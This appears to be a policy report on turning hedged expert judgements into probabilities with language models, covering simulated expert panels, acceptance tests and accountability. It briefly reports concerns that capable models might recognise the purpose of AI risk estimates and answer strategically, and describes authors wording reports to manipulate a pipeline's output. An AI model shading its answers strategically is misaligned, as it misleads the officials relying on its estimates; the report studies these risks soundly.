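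The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%. Part of this contrast arises because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a count of attackers has no upper limit.

Small gaps between human and simulated estimates compound because the total risk is a product of several estimates. If a simulated panel's estimates of the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack are each half the human panel's, its total is an eighth of the human total. In the study, the human and simulated estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

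When Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to other models, the errors went in different directions, so an agency couldn't correct them just by scaling every answer up. The table gives the median final answers for the most capable AI considered.

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 panel | Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

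The two model panels' explanations listed much the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a crowded criminal market, so an official couldn't have decided which number to trust by reading them.

The simulated experts in the original study also sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable AI, which was illogical because the prompt told them it could do everything the weaker one could. Murray, Quarks and their co-authors suggest that the models may have reacted to how relevant each example task looked. The humans saw all the tasks at once, which would have made it easier to stay consistent, but one apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure three times lower.

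The third comparison was with a 2019 study by Jonathan Bamber and colleagues of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level, and it showed weak agreement at best. For 2050 under strong warming, both model panels had medians of about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts. For 2300, the two model panels differed by a factor of 2.6. The study is also old enough to have been in the models' training data.

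Lorenz and Fritz then gave GPT-5.1 new observations, which showed the ice sheets contributing very little beyond their earlier trend since 2018. Its median forecast for 2300 under strong warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. A fall is reasonable, but nobody knows whether a few years of data should move a forecast for 2300 by a fifth, and the researchers make no claim about the size. Their test of sensitivity to evidence can detect a model that ignores evidence but not one that overreacts to it.

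### A correct answer that the summary removed

One failure in the ransomware comparison shows how a Delphi procedure can make estimates worse. The experts had to estimate the average ransom, and their worksheet listed a typical payment of $550,000 and noted that 30% of victims pay. The human experts thought the question was about victims who pay. In each model panel, four of the five panellists multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000.

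The fifth Opus panellist read the question as the humans did and answered $575,000. The mediator's summary then gave a mean of $254,000 and included the comment "one expert estimates notably higher". In the next round, that panellist cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." The fifth GPT-5.1 panellist kept its answer and correctly guessed that the others had factored in the chance of payment.

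Rewording the question fixed the problem, and every panellist then started within 6% of $550,000 at the lowest AI level. But human answers were available to show that something was wrong. The Opus panellists' written reasons didn't mention the multiplication, which appeared only in the model's longer reasoning before it answered. A ministry with only a simulated panel and its short explanations would have seen four experts agreeing and a fifth moving towards their view.

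### Too little disagreement

In the ransomware questions, panellists' estimates varied less by role than by model. In the first round, panellists with different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 points, while those with the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. Replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the malware estimates by just 2 to 3 points. Five roles on one model are therefore closer to five readings of one report than to five experts, and the narrow spread after discussion doesn't indicate certainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and the disagreement between models instead.

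Murray, Quarks and their co-authors found similarly narrow ranges. The human experts allowed for more extreme outcomes as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen such systems in use. The simulated experts showed no clear pattern. Ranges that are too narrow can also distort the averages. In a scenario about state espionage, the model received lopsided ranges and returned narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the expected damage. This is partly why the calculation showed current AI making espionage less harmful. Only simulated experts estimated the effect of AI in this scenario and seven others, and the researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

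### Experts who agree and are wrong

Even perfect agreement with human experts would be limited evidence of accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a randomised trial that tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. In the trial, 5.2% of novices with a model and the internet succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The median virologist had predicted 40% and 30%. Superforecasters were closer, at 16% and 8%, but they also expected the models to help.

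Even a simulated panel that reproduced the virologists' views exactly would have been about 35 points too high for the group with a model.

### Confidence in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used a simulated panel to estimate how likely it was that various doubts about such an argument were valid. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini in 40 roles for up to five rounds, stopping early if the estimates were close enough together. The final average gave more weight to panellists whose answers varied least between rounds.

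The panel was first checked on 100 resolved Metaculus questions, where it was better calibrated than the human forecasters because its probabilities were less extreme. It was wrong more often on questions where the panellists disagreed more, although this relationship fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

The doubts themselves are much harder to check. The panel gave 69% to "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" and 71% to "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring". A probability for a claim that already contains "may" has no obvious meaning, though these are only the short labels and the full prompts may have been clearer. Seven of the eight doubts received between 62% and 73%. The standard deviations of 4 to 7 points come from running the procedure ten times, so they measure how repeatable the answers are, not how accurate they are.

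Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case would need very precise probabilities. If an argument has seven independent parts and all must be true, each needs a probability of about 99.3% for the whole to reach 95%, because 0.993⁷ is roughly 0.95. If each part has a probability of 95%, the whole reaches only about 70%. A simulated panel seems unlikely to reliably tell 99.3% from 95%, and human experts would probably struggle too.

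### Doubts from people who build risk models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts. Some participants worried that simulated experts were new and lacked empirical support, but there was also strong interest in testing them, because people who understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity are scarce and expensive. Three of the report's authors also worked on the ransomware study, so the objections come from people close to that work.

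One concern is that using a language model to estimate the danger from language models is circular, because the model shares its design and much of its training with the systems it assesses. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable systems might recognise what the estimates are for and answer strategically. This concern is much weaker for an election than for AI risk, though it would return if the ministry asked how much AI could help someone attack the voter register. Another concern is legitimacy, since policymakers may distrust a simulated panel even where it forecasts as well as people do.

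Workshop participants didn't solve the problem of missing outcomes, but they suggested checking parts of a risk model. Analysts can vary an uncertain input to see whether the conclusion changes, and trials can measure individual steps. The laboratory trial, for example, tested one assumption behind estimates of the annual risk of an epidemic, though it didn't measure the risk itself. Most forecasters had that assumption wrong. For the voter register, the ministry could hire security testers to attempt one stage of the attack, such as getting a staff member's password.

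### Summarising experts or playing them

The ministry can use a model in two different ways to get a probability from Report A's "unlikely". It can ask what the author meant, get perhaps 25%, which is within the American band of 20–45%, and check that answer by calling the author. Or it can tell the model to act as a threat analyst and estimate the chance itself. If the model then gives 35%, the author can't confirm that number, because it is the model's own estimate and not a reading of what the author meant. Both numbers could easily end up in a column headed "expert estimate", so the second needs the label "simulated" wherever it appears.

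Evidence that a model estimates risks well is mostly not evidence that it interprets expert reports well, or the reverse. The correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with benchmark scores are for a model's own estimates, so they give no reason to think it interprets "unlikely" as the expert intended. A model that interprets probability words perfectly may still lack the information to estimate a risk to voter registers. A simulated panel also can't stand in for the experts who wrote particular reports. The two human groups in the malware study were 16.6 points apart, and even a panel that matches one group's average can't show what any individual in that group believes.

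The warnings transfer better, since an ambiguous question can mislead either kind of system. The ransom case also applies directly to summaries of real experts, because the mediator's only job was to summarise. It reported that one estimate was high but left out the useful information, which was that one panellist had understood the question differently.

A ministry could leave the estimates to human experts and use the model only as the mediator. The experts who wrote Reports A and B would each give a number and their reasons, the model would draft an anonymous summary, and both experts would check it before revising their estimates. The draft should quote the reasons behind an unusual estimate and list any differences in how the experts understood the question. A full Delphi study takes months, but with two experts and one question this might take an afternoon.

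## Testing a pipeline before relying on it

Most of the faults described so far are in how a pipeline handles the reports, so a ministry can test for them within days, without waiting for an election. The acceptance test below checks single readings first, then combinations of reports, and finally outcomes, because a misreading of "likely" would distort every later result.

### Checking the test itself

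A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the ministry should begin by running the unchanged pipeline twice on the same reports. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses this "null test" to separate real changes in a model's behaviour from noise. The two runs should agree on average, and the typical gap between their probabilities for a single report shows how much variation to expect from noise alone.

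The ministry should also plant an error of known size. For example, a colleague could lower some readings by five points without telling the person who analyses the results. If the analysis misses the planted error, it will probably miss a real one.

The test has to use the same settings as the daily work. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, some of it harmful, and checked whether this affected its other behaviour. When the model reasoned before answering, no effect appeared until more than three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

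### The authors' own numbers

To check whether the model reads hedges correctly, the ministry asks authors to write down privately the probability they mean by each judgement. They should do this after finishing the text but before anyone knows the outcome. Choosing a number before writing might change their wording.

A single number may not show how loosely an author uses a phrase. Wintle and colleagues describe a fuller method, in which people rate how well various numbers fit a phrase, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If an author rates 70% at 1 and 60% at 0.8, reading the phrase as 60% is a small error, but it would be a misreading if the author had rated 60% at 0.1. Busy analysts may only have time to give a best number and a range.

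The ministry then averages the model's errors separately for numbers above and below 50%. A model that pulls everything towards 50% reads high numbers too low and low numbers too high, and these errors would offset each other in a single average. The ministry also compares the model with the fixed table of human readings. If the table comes as close to the authors' numbers as the model does, the ministry can use the table instead.

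A model can pass this part of the test without reading the reports properly, because its own estimate of an event's probability will often be close to the experts' estimate. The next part distinguishes between the two estimates.

### Claims the model believes and disbelieves

The ministry asks the model for its own forecasts of many future events, in conversations that contain no reports. It picks events the model rates above 80% and others it rates below 20%, and puts both kinds into the same sentence, such as "The author believes it is likely that ...". If the readings are higher for the events the model believes in, and human readers show no such gap, the model is importing its own beliefs. (With the authors' numbers as well, the ministry can estimate b and c in the formula for prior import.)

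The results need to be broken down by phrase. In the 2024 experiment by Belem and colleagues, "possible" accounted for about half of the average gap, so a pipeline could look acceptable overall and still be useless for that word. Similarly, Kaplan found in a preliminary run that the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although two of the seven clearly shifted.

### Adding a copy

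Adding a copy of a report should not change the answer, because a copy contains no new evidence. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) offer a good design for testing this in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models had little evidence except the news reports in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of claims each model accepted as true.

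| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 71 | 44 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 | 21 | 90 | 50 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 85 | 100 | 0 |

All four models are old or small by now, but their results are still useful for designing a test. Three copies affected phi4 more than ten did, so the ministry should try several numbers of copies. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that nearly every claim was true after one report, so copies could add almost nothing. The ministry can avoid that problem by asking for a probability and choosing cases where the first answer is moderate.

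The note made Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrect. The model accepted 64% of the claims after one report, but none after three copies of that report with the note. Three copies provide the same evidence as one, so a shift in either direction is a fault.

The test also needs reworded copies. Metales and colleagues had three models rewrite 200 articles each, and their software for finding near-identical texts linked none of the 600 rewrites to the originals.

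A pipeline that ignores every additional report would pass all of these tests. The ministry should also add a report with separate evidence and check that the answer changes, since the double-counting experiment showed how much evidence an overly strict rule can discard. Real second reports often repeat some of the first report's evidence and add some of their own. The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to medical reviews that Krishna and colleagues cite, tells reviewers to link all reports of one study but keep the useful information from each.

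### Changing the order, the wording and the name

Three reports can appear in six orders, and the answer should be the same for all of them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found measurable order effects, because each new message acts on an answer that earlier messages have already shifted. The ministry can also check that the answer stays the same when it rewords the sentences around a hedge, or changes the author's name and irrelevant personal details. It should keep the hedge, the agency and the date unchanged, because those are allowed to affect the reading.

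Changes in opposite directions cancel in an average, so this part of the test should measure the size of each change, regardless of direction, and compare it with the null test. It should also count how often the model falls back on exactly 50%. In the urn game described earlier, bias appeared in those refusals, not in the trust the model expressed when it did answer.

### Removing one report at a time

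Removing one report at a time shows whether the pipeline ignores a report or lets one report decide everything. But it can understate a report's influence when another report repeats the same judgement. In the invented example, averaging the log-odds of the three reports gives a probability of 0.68 for an on-time election. Removing Report A lowers this only to 0.66, because Report C repeats Report A's judgement. Removing both lowers it to 0.60, the probability from Report B alone. After removing single reports, the ministry should therefore remove reports that share a source as a group.

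Some of the removed reports should contradict the model's own forecast. *Evidence Integration* found that models adopt a source's errors more often when the wrong answer is already plausible to them, so a test using only reports that match the model's forecast would be too easy. The ministry should also run the pipeline with every report removed. If this leaves the answers to many questions unchanged, the pipeline is mostly returning the model's own forecasts.

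When a removal has a strange effect, a record of each step helps to find the cause. The system in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) records a starting probability and a multiplier on the odds for each further piece of evidence, and code then applies the multipliers. Because the system recorded each multiplier and not just a final probability, a language model could check the multipliers for a set of share-price questions after the events. It judged that 73% pointed in the right direction and 66% were about the right size.

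### Logical consistency

Some errors are visible from the probabilities alone. If a pipeline gives 60% for an on-time election and 50% for the opposite, at least one number must be wrong. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten rules of this kind into automatic tests. One is that opposites must sum to one. Another concerns conditional probabilities:

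P(no funding) × P(postponement, given no funding) = P(no funding and postponement).

With the earlier invented figures of 50% and 45%, the chance of both must be 22.5%. A pipeline that answers 35% has contradicted itself.

The researchers measure a violation by the profit that somebody could make for certain by betting against the forecasts. For opposites with probabilities p and q, it is

−2 log [√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

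The probabilities given to an event and its negation should add up to 100%. A pair of 50% and 60% is ten points over and scores 0.01, the test's threshold for failure. A pair of 89% and 1% is ten points under but scores nearly six times as much, because errors near 0% or 100% count more on this measure.

OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, broke the rule about opposites in 58% and 52% of cases on two sets of questions, and the conditional rule in 41% and 66%. Across the forecasters tested, worse violations of the conditional rule correlated with worse Brier scores, at 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets. For opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so that check is a poor guide to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested only a few forecasters, and part of the pattern arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

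Newer systems still break these rules. Yuan, Alur and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with web search in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). The mean squared error for opposites was 0.047, which means the sums typically missed 100% by about 22 points. For sets of three or more outcomes, the typical miss was 47 points. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) cites research in which people's probabilities for two opposites summed to about 100%, but those for three or more outcomes summed to more. However, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested questions correctly. How the questions were asked may explain some of the disagreement, since Filbry and colleagues treat consistency within one conversation as a weaker requirement than consistency across separate conversations.

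A pipeline can pass the checks and still give wrong probabilities. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the check on opposites and at least two others. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions, and it became more consistent but not reliably more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues asked a language model without special training to reconcile the forecasts, it removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model they trained for the task, which could read the reasoning behind each forecast, removed 82–90% of the violations and improved the score by 9%.

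The checks also can't show whether the model has understood the experts. A model that reads "likely" as 95% and "unlikely" as 5% is consistent, even if the experts meant something less extreme. If the pipeline's code forces the totals to 100%, it will always pass, so the ministry should run the checks on the uncorrected numbers.

### Scoring resolved questions

The last part compares the pipeline's Brier score with those of two simpler methods on the same questions: the plain average of the readings, and the model's forecast without the reports. If the pipeline does worse than the plain average, its way of combining reports is making the forecasts worse. If it does no better than the model alone, the reports have added nothing measurable, and the ministry can't present the result as the experts' view. Where the experts' private numbers are available, scoring their average shows how much of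 the error comes from the experts and how much from the reading.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways such a test can mislead. A model's training data may include events after its stated cutoff, so its release date is a safer boundary for choosing questions. Either answer to a question must be knowable by the scoring date. If the questions are scored in September, for example, "Will the election take place by December?" can be included only if it resolved early, and then the answer is almost always yes. Outcomes may also depend on one another, as when a single war delays elections in five countries. Telling the model to ignore later events is no substitute for choosing recent questions, because models can't reliably identify which of their information is too recent, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues.

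The ministry shouldn't base its comparison on calibration alone, because a forecaster that always gives the base rate is well calibrated. The *Pitfalls* paper adds that a more useful forecaster can score worse on this measure.

For risks that can't be scored, such as the attack on the voter register, the ministry has to make do with stand-in quantities whose values are known.

### How many cases are enough

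Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two systems on the same questions. In simplified form, the number of cases is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²,

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and δ is the smallest shift worth finding. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size δ. If s is 0.20, finding a shift of 0.05 in the readings takes about 126 pairs. If s is 0.15 for differences in Brier score, finding a difference of 0.02 takes about 441 resolved questions. Both values of s are assumptions, which a small pilot can replace.

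The cases must be independent. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each question but counts them as one case. Miller found that treating related questions as independent made the standard error on one reading test a third of its correct size. Collecting several answers to the same question still reduces noise. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, taking ten answers to each instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

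Running several tests also raises the risk of a false alarm. With six independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this with Holm's method, which sets the strictest threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the larger ones. At the strictest threshold for six tests, the number of pairs needed rises from 126 to about 194.

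Small samples can mislead. Cao and colleagues report that dropping the check for overlapping evidence worsened their Brier score from 0.0764 to 0.0824, but they had only 37 events. With s at 0.15, the smallest difference they could reliably detect is about 0.07, more than ten times the difference they found.

Faults of calibration take much longer to find than faults of reading. Suppose a pipeline gives 75% to events whose true chance is 70%, because it reads every report five points too high. A comparison with the authors' numbers finds this in about 126 pairs. In the Brier score, the error costs only 0.05² = 0.0025 on average, compared with a pipeline that answers 70%. Meanwhile the difference between the two scores jumps about with the outcomes, with a standard deviation of

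2 × 0.05 × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.046.

The formula then requires about 2,600 resolved questions. A ministry with 100 questions a year would need 26 years to collect that many. Even the 441 would take more than four years, and the ministry will have replaced the model by then. The reading tests take a few days once the authors have supplied their numbers. The model calls are also cheap. The main experiment by Shao and colleagues, which used four models and 2,976 cases under four prompts, cost $99.45.

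### A test record and a decision rule

Before testing, the ministry sets a limit for each part. A part passes only if the whole 95% interval lies within the limit, and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval crosses the limit, the result is undecided, because a part can have a large fault even when its test result isn't statistically significant.

The ministry should reject a pipeline if its readings don't match the authors' numbers well enough, if the model's own beliefs affect its readings of most phrases, or if removing the reports hardly changes its answers. If any of these three tests is inconclusive, the ministry should collect more cases before using the pipeline. If the pipeline passes all three but another test fails or is inconclusive, the ministry can use it for the steps that passed and leave the rest to a person or a simple formula. It should accept the whole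 pipeline only if every test passes, including the test that the pipeline gets a better Brier score than the model does without the reports.

Every entry in this record is invented.

| Part | Cases | Result (95% interval) | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pipeline run twice | 126 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | ±0.02 | Pass |
| Planted shift of 0.05 | 126 | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) | above 0 | Pass |
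| Reading minus author's number, above 50% | 126 | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.02) | ±0.05 | Pass |
| Reading minus author's number, below 50% | 126 | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) | ±0.05 | Pass |
| Believed minus disbelieved claims | 126 | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) | ±0.05 | Pass |
| The same, "possible" only | 30 | 0.21 (0.12 to 0.30) | ±0.05 | Fail |
| Shift after a reworded copy | 126 | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.12) | ±0.05 | Fail |
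| Shift after an independent report | 126 | 0.12 (0.09 to 0.15) | above 0.05 | Pass |
| Order, wording or name changed, beyond noise | 126 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | 0.05 | Pass |
| Answer moves the right way after a removal | 126 | 89% (82% to 93%) | at least 80% | Pass |
| Opposites off by more than ten points | 126 | 3% (1% to 8%) | at most 10% | Pass |
| Brier score minus plain average's | 60 of 441 | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) | below 0.02 | Undecided |
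| Brier score minus model's without reports | 60 of 441 | −0.02 (−0.06 to 0.02) | below 0 | Undecided |

Under the rule, the ministry restricts this pipeline. The ministry may use the model's readings of every term except "possible", which an analyst interprets. A person checks which reports share a source before they are combined, and the official sees the plain average of the separate sources until enough questions have resolved. The ministry repeats every part of the test except the last two rows whenever the model changes. It should also repeat them at regular intervals because, as Kaplan points out, providers sometimes update a model without changing its name.

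## Delegating the conversion in intelligence and policy work

Even if a pipeline passes its acceptance test, an agency must still decide who is accountable for the probabilities the pipeline produces. Governments and international panels are already making similar decisions about language models. Several of the bodies discussed here use models for related work, but none has publicly described using one to turn hedged expert reports into probabilities.

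### What agencies use, test and plan

British officials already use a tool called Consult to sort replies to public consultations. Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) describes its use in a review of the water industry that drew more than 50,000 responses. The tool grouped the responses into themes in about two hours at a cost of £240, and human experts spent 22 hours checking the output. According to DSIT's *Consult*, the government's public record of the tool, the model classifies whether each response agrees with the proposal, generates topics, merges duplicates, rewrites the topics in neutral language and matches them to the responses. None of these steps records how certain a respondent was, so Consult doesn't capture hedges. Its sign-up page, *Consult* (2026), has a waiting list, and officials plan a full rollout across government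 in 2027.

The Department for Transport has published a technical evaluation of a similar tool (*AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation*). *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from the housing ministry (MHCLG), describes a pilot in which AI helps to group and summarise comments on local development plans, to give planning officers more time for judgement.

American intelligence agencies have gone further. By June 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, was routinely circulating AI-generated products. Each carries a standard notice that no human has touched it, according to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. No human was involved in writing it, according to Semafor's *CIA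 creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026).

The CIA plans to put AI coworkers in all its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes Ellis as saying that they "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will "help draft key judgments". Key judgements are where a report says that something is "likely", so a model that drafts them may also choose the hedge. A reader then couldn't tell whether the word reflects an expert's belief. The centre on AI and security at RAND, a research organisation, is developing "AI analysts" to carry out its own research.

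The IPCC has been much more restrictive. Its guidance for a special report on cities lets authors use AI for tasks such as searching and translation, with checks, but not for writing assessment text, summarising or drawing conclusions. Each chapter team must declare its use of AI. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a workshop paper that the panel hasn't endorsed, lists assigning confidence or likelihood ratings among the things AI "cannot do". The University of Reading's *IPCC Workshops Impact Report* covers the workshops, whose recommendations are now for the panel to consider. The UN Environment Programme also barred AI-generated text from its latest global assessment, and required prior approval and public disclosure for other uses.

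### Models as critics of forecasts

People can also set the probability themselves and have a model criticise their reasons. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd forecasting programme that has now closed, encouraged this. According to RAND's archive, forecasters made 200,901 forecasts and wrote 183,752 rationales explaining their numbers. RAND used the combined forecasts in its policy research.

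A guide from the RAND Forecasting Initiative suggested that forecasters use a model to summarise long sources, find base rates and look for gaps in their arguments. In its example, a forecaster in May 2022 gave an 11% chance that Vladimir Putin would cease to be president before March 2023. The forecaster added 7% for ill health, 1% for a popular uprising, half of 5% for removal by the elite and half of 2% for resignation, which comes to 11.5%. The forecaster found Claude's requests for evidence behind these figures useful. Claude also objected that Putin might lose an election, although none was due before the deadline.

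The forecaster knew enough to reject the bad objection, and the number was still their own. According to the guide, AI tools shouldn't replace a forecaster's own perspective and authorship. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, similarly recommend that analysts add forecasting methods to their existing techniques rather than replace those techniques.

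The archive lists the accuracy rankings, the questions and how the crowd's forecasts moved among its contents, but not the rationales, so future readers may be able to see that the forecasts changed but not why.

### The estimates on Abbottabad

In spring 2011, American analysts suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. President Obama asked his advisers how likely this was. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects their answers from published accounts. The CIA officer leading the search said 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%, and most people said about 80%. The lowest estimate, 30% or 40% depending on the account, came from a "Red Team" whose job was to question the evidence. Obama complained of "not more certainty but more confusion" and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

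Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the president should have received a single figure. If one urn has 40 red marbles out of 100 and an identical-looking urn has 80 out of 100, the chance of drawing red from an urn picked at random is 60%. Anyone who acts as if the chance were lower gives the first urn extra weight for no reason. By the same logic, if estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% seem equally plausible, the president should act on their average, 69%. Leaving out the Red Team's 40% would raise the average to 78%.

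Averaging made sense because, as Morell put it, the advisers were "all looking at the same things". Friedman and Zeckhauser give a contrasting example in which two analysts start from a 5% chance of war. One learns that a country is secretly importing arms and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but if the two pieces of evidence are independent, the Bayesian formula used earlier gives 84%. Whoever merges the estimates therefore has to know what evidence each analyst had.

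Even a well-chosen average would have left out information Obama needed, such as the fact that the Red Team had instructions to be sceptical, or that Morell was thinking of the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons. Friedman told the public radio station WUSF (2014) that the adviser who remembered Iraq had openly told Obama he was "lowballing" his estimate a bit. A pipeline would have recorded Morell's 60% as his belief, when he had apparently already lowered it.

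The average also doesn't show whether waiting would help. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this an estimate's responsiveness, meaning how far it might move as new information arrives. They invent several situations in which the current chance that bin Laden is there is 70%. In one, a month's further study could only move it to 60% or 80%. In another, there is a 15% chance of learning that he definitely isn't there and a 35% chance of learning that he definitely is. A president might act at once in the first situation and wait in the second, but a pipeline that returned only "70%" would give the same answer in both. In *Analytic Confidence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) add that a probability also leaves out how reliable the evidence is and how widely reasonable people could differ.

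Some people doubt that Obama made a mistake. *The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, disputes that he ever concluded the odds were 50/50, citing his later remark that the probabilities "disguised uncertainty". On this view, he was acknowledging that he had to decide without knowing. If so, a model that converted his "50/50" to 0.50 would misread him too. But even Friedman and Zeckhauser would want a pipeline to return a separate statement of responsiveness alongside the 69%.

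### False precision and lost dissent

A figure such as 67% for the invented election looks like a measurement, and an official who sees only that number can't tell that other formulas gave 36% and 90%. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that vague words don't remove the problem, because "remote" could mean one in ten or one in a million, and a decision-maker has to act on some number anyway. If nothing favours one part of a 55–80% range over another, an official who must choose now should act on the midpoint, 67.5%.

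That is a good answer when a decision can't wait. But much of the range for Report A exists only because nobody has asked its author what "likely" meant, and a phone call could settle that. This makes the reading highly responsive in Friedman and Zeckhauser's sense, so the ministry should see the range and how to narrow it, especially since 67.5% is so close to its 65% threshold.

Averaging also hides disagreement. An average of 69% could come from four advisers who all said about 69%, or from a group split between 40% and 95%. A model can also leave out dissenting views earlier, when it summarises the reports. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Pfaff (2026) warns that generative AI may push analysts towards mainstream interpretations. Pfaff doesn't measure this effect, but the simulated panellist who gave up the correct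 reading of the ransom question shows how it could happen.

Dissent doesn't always deserve equal weight, though. Friedman and Zeckhauser would discount the Red Team's estimate because it was slanted on purpose. A pipeline can also print the individual estimates beside the average with almost no extra work. For political forecasts, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) similarly shows probabilities from experts, a forecasting community and AI systems side by side, along with the AI systems' reasons.

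### Who answers for the number

Suppose the ministry relies on a pipeline's estimate of 78% and the government then postpones the election. Report A's author can say they wrote only "likely". The official can say they followed the procedure, and the model's developer can say they made no promises about elections. Each has a reasonable excuse, so nobody has much reason to find the mistake.

The IPCC's guidance makes authors fully responsible for their text, whatever tools they use. The geospatial agency's notice is useful because readers learn that no person has checked the product, but it doesn't name anyone responsible for errors. A named official should sign for each probability and be able to explain how the pipeline produced it. This could improve on present practice, because it is easier to hold somebody to "70%" than to "a realistic possibility", and Friedman and Zeckhauser mention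 the suspicion that analysts hedge partly to avoid blame.

A signature does little good if officials accept whatever the model returns. Pfaff argues that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, and that analysts under time pressure may accept them uncritically. The IPCC paper raises the same concern about large volumes of output. Neither source measures the problem, but the figures for Consult show how limited human checking can be. Experts spent 22 hours on 50,000 responses, or about 1.6 seconds each, so they can't have read them all carefully. They presumably checked the themes or a sample.

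That may be enough to check broad themes in a consultation. An official with three election reports has time to read every relevant passage and write down their own interpretation before seeing the model's. The example from the forecasting guide suggests that people can catch a model's errors when they know the subject and already have a view.

### Pressure from authors and politics

Authors who know how a pipeline works can word their reports to influence its output. The average of the three invented readings is 0.67, and the ministry will fund its contingency plan if the average falls below 0.65. If Report B's author wants the plan funded, they need to lower the model's reading of their report from 0.60 to below 0.53. They could keep the same hedge, since its official band extends down to just over 0.50. Deleting the sentence about the dissenting colleague might lower the reading to 0.55,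 and more alarming prose around the hedge could then bring it below 0.53.

The IPCC paper discusses whether bad actors could craft inputs that make an AI system promote weak papers or suppress important ones, but it gives no case of this happening to an assessment. People also exaggerate to sway other people, and Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that the 95% estimate for Abbottabad may have been strategic. They reply that colleagues who notice such behaviour can give the person's judgments less weight in future. A ministry can do this only if it keeps a record for each author. It can also compare the model's reading with a fixed table of word probabilities, which ignores the surrounding prose, though an author could still choose a stronger word.

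Political slant can come from the reports as well as from the model. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered 19 intelligence products retracted or substantially revised because, it said, they were not independent of politics. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them in a review of hundreds of reports from the past decade. The board advises the president, so its choices could be politically slanted too. Whether or not the board was right, an agency can't assume that a faithful reading of a human-written report is politically neutral.

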